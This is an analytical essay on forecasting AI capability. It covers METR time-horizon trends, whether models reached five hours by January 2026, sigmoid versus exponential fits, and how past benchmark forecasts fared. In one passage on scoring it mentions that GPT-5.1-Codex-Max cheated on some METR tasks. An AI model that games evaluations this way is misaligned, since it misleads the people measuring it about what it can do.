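In November 2025, METR made its own projection, starting from the latest model, in an evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. METR used the same kind of bootstrap as for its trend line. Each round recalculated the growth rate of OpenAI's models and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then extended that horizon at that rate. METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the rounds at each future date. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, compared with the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

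### Released by January, or measured by January

METR dates each model by the day its developer first announced it. The measurement comes later, and on METR's account an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Two models matter for the five-hour case:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it on 4 February 2026.

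On New Year's Day, the chart therefore included Claude Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.2. If growth follows the five-hour path, a two-month delay in adding models makes the frontier look more than a quarter lower than it is.

The rules of Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* deal with this well. Only models released by 28 February count, but METR has until 30 April to report their horizons. The market also uses the most comprehensive set of tasks that METR reports, so traders know which number counts if the suite changes.

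METR's November projection also allowed for developers running models internally before release. It dated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two months earlier than its release, in case OpenAI had already been using something equally capable. At a four-month doubling time, this shift raises every later projected value by a factor of 1.4. The shift is needed when projecting what exists inside a company, but not when projecting what the public can use.

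Even the measured rate of past growth depends on the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) stated that horizons had risen about sixfold in the nine months since its paper. That pace is a doubling every three and a half months, or elevenfold growth in a year. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which held the record when the paper was published, had been released several weeks earlier. A sixfold rise over the 311 days from its release to 1 January is a doubling every four months, or about eightfold growth in a year.

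"By January" is ambiguous too. Moving the deadline from the first day of the month to the last raises the doubling time needed to reach five hours from 133 days to 145.

### How wide the forecast should be

Small errors in the growth rate compound. For models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time on TH1.1 is 107 to 161 days. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 10.6 hours at the fast end and 4.8 hours at the slow end. The fast forecast is 1.5 times the slow one after six months, 2.2 times after a year, and 4.9 times after two years.

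METR's interval describes only the trend line. A forecast of a particular model's horizon also has to allow for the distance between that model and the line, and for this statisticians use a prediction interval. For the logarithm of the horizon, in doublings, the textbook formula is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The terms are as follows:

- ŷ is the height of the fitted line on the target date x₀.
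- s is the typical distance of past models from the line.
- t sets the probability of the interval. For 95%, it is 1.96 when the data are plentiful and larger when they are few.
- The 1 under the root stands for the next model's own distance from the line. Without it, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself.
- 1/n, where n is the number of models, covers uncertainty about the line's overall height.
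- The last term covers uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance between the target date and the middle of the data.

In the five-model fit above, s is 0.62 doublings, so a typical model lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.5. The target date is 622 days after the average release date. The three terms under the root are 1, 0.2 and 1.14, so uncertainty about the slope (1.14) contributes slightly more than the scatter of individual models (1). The value of t is 3.18 because there are so few points. The interval extends three doublings, a factor of about eight, on either side of the central forecast of 2.1 hours, from 16 minutes to 17 hours.

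An interval that wide is nearly useless for planning, but fitting only five points makes it wider than it needs to be. METR had measured other models from those years, and including them would lower t and shrink the last two terms. Even if the line were known perfectly, though, the 95% interval would still extend by a factor of 2.3 each way if the scatter stayed at 0.62 doublings. A realistic interval for the five-hour case therefore extends by a factor of between 2.3 and eight each way.

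The formula assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent, but in METR's data they are not, because all the models attempt the same tasks and so share many errors.

It also assumes that the slope will not change. This assumption is more serious, and past residuals cannot test it. METR attributed most of its uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about how well its tasks represent real work.

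Traders in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, another small Manifold market, gave a range based on judgement. The record at the start was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The market's creator calculated that a nine-month doubling time would lead to about six hours, seven months to eight hours, and 5.3 months to 12 hours. At one point, traders gave an 18% chance to a result below six hours and 11% to 24 hours or more, leaving about 70% for the fourfold range in between. No single bracket had more than 22%.

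### Did the frontier reach five hours?

Six weeks before the deadline, the projection looked likely to fail. To be on track for five hours, the frontier horizon needed to be about four hours on 19 November 2025, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released that day, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR noted that this result fell between the four-month and seven-month trends and was compatible with both.

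Claude Opus 4.5 followed within days. METR measured its horizon at 289 minutes on TH1, the suite in use when the projection was made, 11 minutes short of five hours. That figure was still the one in circulation on 3 January, when the description of AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein on an AI safety research podcast, gave the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes.

Later that month, METR changed task suites and published a new value of 320 minutes for the same model. METR first estimated GPT-5.2 at 6.6 hours, with an interval from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes (Dan, 2026, *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News*). After the March correction, the estimate was about six hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee.

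| Model and test | Horizon | Five hours reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | No, by 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 tasks rerun with new software | 4 h 30 min | No, by 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 before the correction | 5 h 20 min | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, TH1.1 before the correction | 6.6 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, TH1.1 after the correction | about 6 hours | Yes |

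Whether a model reached five hours by January 2026 depends on the suite, because METR published TH1 values only for models up to November 2025. On TH1, the last candidate is Claude Opus 4.5, which falls just short. On TH1.1, GPT-5.2 also counts and is well above five hours. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the result would be uncertain even on TH1.1, because METR's March correction is up to 20%, and a reduction of a little over 6% would bring the model's 320 minutes below five hours.

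On balance the projection came true, though either suite could reasonably be used to judge it. A strict reading would use TH1, the only suite a forecaster in early 2025 could have meant. But the forecast was about what released models could do, and METR considered TH1.1 the better test of that. GPT-5.2 was also publicly available before the deadline, though METR had not yet measured it.

The two suites nearly agree when compared on growth instead of hours. For the projection to hold, the horizon had to rise 5.1-fold from that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 56 minutes on TH1 and 60 on TH1.1 in METR's comparison of the suites. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 5.2 times as long on TH1 and 5.3 times as long on TH1.1. A forecast of "about five times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same tasks" would have been right on both suites.

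As a central forecast, five hours was 4% too high against Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1 and too low by a factor of 1.2 against GPT-5.2. Both errors are far inside a factor of two. The seven-month trend gave 2.7 hours, which was too low by a factor of 1.8 or 2.2 respectively, and a forecast of no change was off by a factor of five or six. The five-hour projection was more accurate than these two forecasts against either model. The round four-month rate did about as well as the projection. It gave 5.8 hours, which was further from the result for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1 but closer to the one for GPT-5.2.

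"At least five hours" would have been an easier forecast to get right. It would still have been true if the frontier had jumped to 20 hours by January, although the growth rate behind it would have been badly wrong.

### How much one correct forecast shows

The measurement is too imprecise to single out one growth rate. On TH1, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If we take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes as exact, any doubling time between 70 and 346 days would have produced a result inside that interval. That range includes both the seven-month trend and a three-month trend. On TH1.1, the interval is 170 to 729 minutes, which narrows the range to 86 to 207 days and only just rules out the seven-month trend of 212 days.

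These ranges are somewhat too wide, because errors that affect both models cancel in a comparison. GPT-5.2's result is further evidence against slow growth, since even the lower end of its interval, 3 hours 20 minutes, is above the 2.7 hours that the seven-month trend projected. But the interval extends to 17 hours 30 minutes, so it is also compatible with growth much faster than was needed to reach five hours.

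Suppose that frontier models scatter around their trend by 0.62 doublings, as in the five-model fit, and that the scatter follows a normal distribution. The TH1 result for Claude Opus 4.5 is then about twice as probable under a four-month doubling time as under a seven-month one, and the TH1.1 result is about three times as probable. By this rough calculation, someone who began with even odds between the two rates should end up giving the faster one a probability of roughly 70 to 75%, which leaves the slower one at least a one-in-four chance. The calculation compares the two rates only for 2025 and does not show that either would continue in 2026.

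METR's scoring decisions can also move a horizon by more than the 11 minutes, or 4%, by which Claude Opus 4.5 missed five hours on TH1. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting the runs where the model cheated as successes instead raised it by 42%, to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR had reasons for its standard rules, and it warns that reviewing only failed runs, as it did to find the faulty tasks, biases the result upwards. Even so, a gap of 11 minutes is too small to be evidence about the forecasting method.

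The five-hour projection was also lucky in the timing of releases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came out in the last six weeks of the year. If their developers had waited until February to release them, the record on 1 January would have been GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes. The projection would then have been too high by a factor of almost 1.9, and the seven-month trend would have been almost exactly right.

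## Exponential, levelling off or speeding up: the choice of curve

The five-hour projection assumed that growth would continue at a constant percentage rate. Growth could instead follow a logistic curve, which is S-shaped (a sigmoid) and looks exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling. It could also be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. People defend all three shapes using the same METR data.

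### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls as the value rises:

growth rate = k × (1 − y / L)

Here y is the current value, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is very close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, at half the ceiling, and flattens after that.

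A logistic curve diverges slowly from the exponential it started on. It lies below that exponential by the fraction y / L, where y is its current value and L is its ceiling. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50%, or one doubling, at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling. It does not exceed the ordinary scatter of METR's early models around their trend (0.62 doublings) until the time horizon reaches about 35% of its ceiling.

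On a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months, a time horizon takes just under 13 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half, the inflection point. To detect the levelling off a year before that point, a forecaster would have to notice that horizons were about 10% below the exponential trend, but METR's interval for GPT-5 alone extends nearly a factor of two in each direction.

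*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect measurements cannot always reveal where growth will level off. If growth follows the logistic formula exactly, three exact values are enough to determine the whole curve, including its ceiling. But real growth can slow down in other ways. The paper describes a family of curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling and slow down only after that. No amount of data from the exponential part can show whether the ceiling is low or high. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still gives a number for the ceiling, but that number comes from the choice of formula.

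The resulting errors also tend to go in one direction, with the slowdown predicted too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the case numbers came in. Until the real inflection arrived, each new fit placed it close to the date of the forecast, so a forecaster would have kept concluding that growth was about to slow. Forecasts of peak oil have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted a global peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept expecting one soon while production went on rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

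*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, attributes underestimated ceilings partly to the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow. It recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling, and reports that some specialists trust no estimate of a ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) similarly found, using simulated data, that observations from the early and middle stages gave a usable growth rate but an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling.

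Epidemiologists have an easier task than AI forecasters because they have frequent case counts and good reason to expect a ceiling, but they still usually recognise turning points late. In Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* identified three turning points between five and ten days after they happened. With data up to one day after the last turning point, it estimated a final total of 223 cases (interval 200 to 247). Four days later the estimate was 271, and by early June it had settled at 249, just outside the first interval. The outbreak had levelled off in late March and picked up again a month later, so a ceiling estimated from the first wave would have been wrong even if the curve fitted well.

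Knowledge from outside the data can improve a forecast. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, estimates of the epidemic's final size settled once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The estimates also improved when the researchers assumed a realistic date for the turning point, which they could narrow down because the mosquitoes that spread the disease become scarce from May. For AI, the equivalent would be knowledge about what drives the trend, such as a limit on computing power.

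### A plateau in METR's data?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers took 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve to their horizons:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

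The ceiling is γ, and the other two parameters set the curve's steepness and the date of its inflection. The best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. If this fit is right, the rapid progress since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 is the nearly straight middle of an S-curve, and the slowdown has already begun.

Ge and colleagues present this as contradicting METR, which they say found an inflection far in the future. Kwa and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss alternative curves. They write that the first part of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". That agrees with the statistical work on S-curves and counts against reading a date for the plateau off the chart.

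A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so the single-sigmoid fit can be tested. Ge and colleagues do not report the ceiling, but METR's TH1 values for the neighbouring models give a good estimate. The horizon was 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August. Interpolating between them gives about 114 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, and so a ceiling of about 228 minutes, or 3.8 hours. The fitted curve misses the 15 models by only about five minutes on average, so its actual ceiling should be within about half an hour of this estimate.

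Seven weeks before the preprint's date of 9 February, METR had already published a higher value on the same suite, 289 minutes (4.8 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5. That model is not among the 15. Its horizon is too uncertain to refute a ceiling of 3.8 hours (228 minutes) by itself, but including it would have changed the fit a great deal. The squared errors of all 15 models add up to about 410. A curve already at its ceiling would miss Claude Opus 4.5 by 61 minutes, a squared error of about 3,700.

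Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, is stronger evidence. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, three times the implied ceiling. That value comes from TH1.1, on which most recent models score higher. Repeating the interpolation with the TH1.1 values for o3 and GPT-5 gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours before METR's March correction, would then be almost at the ceiling, and Claude Opus 4.6 would be at more than twice the ceiling. Barry's robustness checks gave lower estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, between seven and eight hours, but these are still well above 5.4. Only the bottom of METR's own interval, at five hours, is below the ceiling.

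Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this case as its main example of a trend that forecasters declared over too early. It also cites the United Nations, which kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off. According to the post, all exponential growth ends, but there is no reason why it should end just when someone analyses it.

The seven-month doubling trend also projected badly. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025, it gives a little over three hours a year later, about a quarter of the value for Claude Opus 4.6. The single sigmoid failed because growth did not slow, but that does not mean growth continued at METR's original rate.

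### Two sigmoids multiplied together

The single sigmoid is only the simpler of two models in the paper. The other is an attempt to explain the trend. It separates what a language model can do by itself from what it gains through training in step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

For models without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. In the main version, base capability and reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid over time. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues conclude that base capabilities were levelling off just as reasoning took over, and that progress will stop without another breakthrough as important as reasoning. They leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

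This model projects much more near-term growth than the single sigmoid does. A forecaster using it in February 2026 would have expected capability to stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections multiply each other. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection and levels off after the last. In between, it keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate, because the sigmoids stop contributing one after another. The simplified version therefore cannot reproduce the shortening of METR's doubling times after 2023, which requires the growth rate to rise. The fitted model can produce a rise, because its reasoning term switches on partway through, but the theorem does not cover that model. Ge and colleagues also assume that the technologies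 multiply each other, which they say needs substantial work to validate.

They compare five fits by their mean squared error, measured in minutes. The last column is the square root, which is easier to interpret.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 min |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | Passes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 min |
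| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 min |
| Base × reasoning, splines | Passes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 min |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | Passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 min |

The table strongly favours the sigmoid, but only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error shown in the table. The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. If γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version of the base-times-reasoning model becomes a plain exponential like METR's. It is more flexible than the plain exponential, so it should fit at least as well, yet its error is more than eight times larger. This must be mostly due to how it was fitted. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

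These weaknesses matter less given the paper's stated goal, which is to highlight the fragility of exponential forecasts rather than to establish a forecast of its own. It calls continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title stating that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but its abstract keeps the same modest aim. The paper does show that a high R² for an exponential does not rule out other curves, but its suggestion that the slowdown had already begun looks wrong in hindsight.

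### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

Squared error in minutes and squared error in logarithms favour different curves because they give the models very different weights. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of 5.4 minutes adds only 29 to the sum of squared errors in minutes. If the same curve is 10% too low for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 146 minutes instead of 162, it adds 262. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and a curve can miss every model before 2024 by a large factor while barely increasing the total error.

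METR fits its trend line to the logarithms of its time horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for GPT-2 as for the newest model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also converts METR's horizons to logarithms before looking for a change in the growth rate.

Changing the error measure can also overturn a result that favours faster growth. In 2025 an amateur analyst compared an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, on METR's horizons up to GPT-5. The software fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms. The hyperbola's total squared error was 0.21, against 1.29 for the exponential, which seemed to be evidence that growth was speeding up. A second analyst noticed the mismatch. With both curves fitted to the raw horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. The exponential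 also fitted better when both used logarithms, and the first analyst accepted the correction.

For a year-ahead forecast, fitting in logarithms is better than fitting in minutes, because the factor-of-two standard measures errors as ratios. Fitting in minutes has the advantage of giving more weight to the newest models, the only ones that would show a recent slowdown. A fit in logarithms since 2019 gives those models little weight. A forecaster worried about a plateau can get the same benefit by fitting logarithms to recent models only, though the slope will be less certain.

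### The case for speeding up

Kwa and colleagues themselves give one argument for superexponential growth. If an AI system could do everything that human experts can do, however long it takes them, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

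When METR published its results in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last. He and his co-author Eli Lifland calculated that on this path AI would match human professionals in 2028. Kokotajlo also argued that the speed-up should begin well before then. He reasoned that a model that can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks must lack some skill that matters only for the longer ones. Moving from six-minute to one-hour tasks probably requires many new skills, but moving from one-day to ten-day tasks probably requires few. If models acquire skills at a steady rate, the later doublings should therefore take less time.

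The argument from infinity depends on what counts as a long task, because METR times only successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would never have managed it. People do not reliably complete such tasks, so a system could equal them without an infinite horizon. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, its growth need not speed up within the next twelve months.

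The argument from skills is more useful because it makes a claim about ordinary task lengths, but it rests on a guess about how skills are distributed. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, which supports the idea that some doublings are easier than others. Models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could be an effect of the tasks. The fast growth since then, from under an hour to about 12 hours, took place above that range, and there is no sign yet that difficulty flattens again for the longest tasks.

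METR's horizons up to early 2025 show less acceleration than Kokotajlo predicted. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, GPT-4 one of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and o3 one of 110 minutes in April 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a curve through GPT-2 and o3 reaches 5.4 minutes in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. With a constant doubling time, the curve reaches that level at the end of 2022, about two and a half months too early. A curve fits all three models if each doubling takes about 2.5% less time than the last. Three models are very little evidence, though, and using the values from the TH1.1 task suite for GPT-4 and o3 raises the estimate to about 6%.

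Kokotajlo said in 2025 that if the trend was already speeding up, this would be clear by the summer. No speed-up was clear by then, because GPT-5's first published value was close to the old trend. The evidence for faster growth came later, from Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors and from the remeasurement on TH1.1.

That evidence also fits more than one curve. The doubling time could be shrinking continuously, or it could have dropped once, around 2024, and stayed constant since. Either would put recent models above the long-run line, but only continuous shrinking implies that progress will be faster next year than this year. Kwa and colleagues recommended a statistical test for a break in the trend, and said a one-time gain from new training methods could explain the faster growth.

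### Measuring models against people

An independent reanalysis of METR's data from early 2026 finds much stronger acceleration by replacing the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human contractors at each task length. The contractors are less reliable than the models on short tasks, but their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. A model's horizon is then the task length at which the two success rates cross, which for GPT-5 was about four and a half hours. Measured this way, horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, and a hyperbola fitted them better than an exponential.

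The length at which the curves cross is

crossing length in minutes = 2^((a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human))

where a is the height of a success curve, on the log-odds scale, for a one-minute task and b is its steepness. When the model's curve becomes as shallow as the human one, the lower part of the fraction goes to zero and the result shoots up to infinity. This almost happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Its steepness was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the contractors, and the crossing length came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, it was 440 minutes.

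The result depends heavily on the contractors, who had a financial incentive to give up on long tasks. Their fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks is 22%. If well-motivated people could manage 50%, the crossing length for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Changing one assumption can therefore cut the measure from 444 billion minutes to 36, which makes it no use for a numerical forecast. It is still fair to ask when models will outperform people at every length METR can test. For METR's ordinary 50% horizon, the same reanalysis found that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola.

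Kwa and colleagues came to the same conclusion with their 12 frontier models. An exponential fitted with an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They also considered a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, but rejected it because 12 points are too few to support the extra parameters. A double exponential with small acceleration is almost identical to an ordinary exponential, so the high R² rules out a dramatic speed-up during the period they studied but not a mild one.

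### What the choice changes after one year

Suppose the next doubling takes four months. The table shows how many times larger the horizon becomes if each later doubling takes the same time as the one before, a little more, or a little less.

| Each doubling takes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 6.7 | 31 | 107 |
| The same time | 8 | 64 | 512 |
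| 5% less time | 9 | 124 | 3,200 |
| 10% less time | 10 | 415 | 3.8 million |

At one year, Kokotajlo's assumption raises the forecast from a factor of 8 to about 10. The difference is 0.4 doublings, less than the typical distance of a single model from the trend line, so the two curves could hardly be distinguished from one year's result. At three years, a one-hour horizon grows to 512 hours on the exponential curve, about three months of full-time work, and to 3.8 million hours on Kokotajlo's, almost 1,900 working years. Four months later, Kokotajlo's curve reaches infinity. Long-range forecasts of AI therefore depend mostly on how much growth speeds up, which the data barely constrain.

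A ceiling can do more damage within a year. If growth is logistic and the forecaster projects an exponential from today's value at the initial rate k, the forecast will be too high by a factor of

1 + (F − 1) × (today's value / ceiling)

where F is the projected year-ahead factor. With F = 8, the forecast stays within a factor of two as long as today's horizon is no more than a seventh of the ceiling. From a one-hour horizon, that means a ceiling of at least seven hours. From a horizon at half the ceiling, the forecast would be 4.5 times too high. Over three years, with F = 512, the ceiling would have to be more than 500 times today's value.

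The curve gives little warning of a nearby ceiling, so forecasters need another way to judge how likely one is. Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who know nothing about a trend's causes should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the blog gets a 22% chance that the AI trend ends within two years. The same formula gives about 12% for one year. If the present trend began only in 2024, when growth seems to have sped up, the one-year figure rises to nearly 30%. The rule is a rough guide at best, because the result depends heavily on the start date.

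For most one-year forecasts, choosing between a constant and a slowly shrinking doubling time matters less than choosing the doubling time. METR's estimates of 196 and 89 days lead to year-ahead factors of 3.6 and 17, a much wider gap than between 8 and 10. But the choice of curve matters more when more doublings fit into the year. If the next doubling takes seven months, making each later one 10% shorter raises the factor only from 3.3 to 3.4. If it takes 89 days, the same assumption raises the factor from 17 to 32, a difference nearly as large as the factor-of-two tolerance.

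## How year-ahead forecasts of AI capability have turned out

The five-hour projection did well, but one success is weak evidence for a method. Other forecasts of AI capability, made roughly six to eighteen months ahead, can now be judged because their target dates have passed or are close enough. Some forecasters only extended a fitted trend, while others relied on judgement, usually informed in part by a trend.

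There are few year-ahead forecasts of AI capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without them, nobody can check whether a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time.

### Comparing misses on different tests

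Most of the forecasts are for the percentage of a benchmark's problems that the best model would solve. An error of ten percentage points matters little around 50% but a lot around 90%, where it separates a model that fails one problem in ten from one that fails none. Odds, the number of problems a model solves for each one it fails, give a fairer comparison. A score of 50% means odds of 1, 80% means odds of 4, and 90% means odds of 9. The size of an error is then the ratio between the forecast odds and the actual odds.

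Using odds also makes benchmark forecasts roughly comparable with time-horizon forecasts. In METR's success formula with a steepness of 1, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success. Real benchmarks mix tasks of many lengths, so the match is approximate, but it is close enough to apply the factor-of-two standard.

### The contest of 2021

In August 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

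The largest miss was on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best model solved 6.9% of them when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. Progress on a video-recognition benchmark was somewhat faster than forecast, while progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether models still recognise images altered to fool them, was somewhat slower.

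The MATH forecast was not unusually cautious for 2021. The same forecasters expected the score to pass 50% only in 2025, and even that surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. He also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

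Some of the miss was bad luck. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, which Steinhardt said was a coincidence. The forecasts would have looked much better if the question had closed a day earlier. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might have been why the MMLU result fell outside his range. He did not think the limit excused his MATH forecast, because he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

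The case is weak evidence about trend projection, because there was hardly a trend to project. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled only two earlier results on MATH, from GPT-2 and GPT-3. The reader suggested looking instead at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks after their publication. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That precedent should have led the forecasters to give much wider ranges.

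Steinhardt's own forecasts were better the next year. In July 2022 he registered forecasts for MATH and MMLU in mid-2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that AI experts in a separate tournament also did fairly well, but generalist forecasters with strong records in other subjects still underestimated progress.

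### A trend line and a crowd, on the same benchmarks

A trend projection and a survey for 2025 allow an unusually clean comparison because they have three benchmarks in common: SWE-bench Verified, which uses software issues; METR's RE-Bench; and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles from professional competitions.

The trend projection comes from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February of that year. They made each forecast in two steps:

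1. They fitted a straight line to frontier models' Elo ratings against release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score, which keeps the forecast below the maximum score.

Before using the method, Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the first group to predict the second, then fitted the first two to predict the third, and so on. For frontier models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. A variant that replaced Elo with a combined benchmark score had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the scores it needed. Some of the test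 periods were only two months long, so the test could not measure how well the method would perform over a year.

The AI Digest, an online publication, ran the survey at the turn of 2025, asking its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

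The table compares both sets of forecasts with the results Epoch AI reported for the end of 2025, and adds the two contest forecasts for which Steinhardt gave figures. For Pimpale and colleagues, it uses the forecast for the best publicly known agent software where they made one. RE-Bench scores are not percentages (a score of 1 matches human experts), so the table gives those misses as plain ratios.

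| Forecaster and method | Target date | Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, judgement | June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0× too low |
| Hypermind contest, judgement | June 2022 | MMLU | 57.1% | 68% | 1.6× too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues, trend | January 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 1.6× too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, trend | January 2026 | Cybench | 66% | 82% | 2.3× too low |
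| Pimpale and colleagues, trend | January 2026 | RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.5× too low |
| AI Digest survey, judgement | December 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 1.7× too high |
| AI Digest survey, judgement | December 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | 2.8× too low |
| AI Digest survey, judgement | December 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost exact |
| AI Digest survey, judgement | December 2025 | OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8× too low |
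| AI Digest survey, judgement | December 2025 | FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | almost exact |

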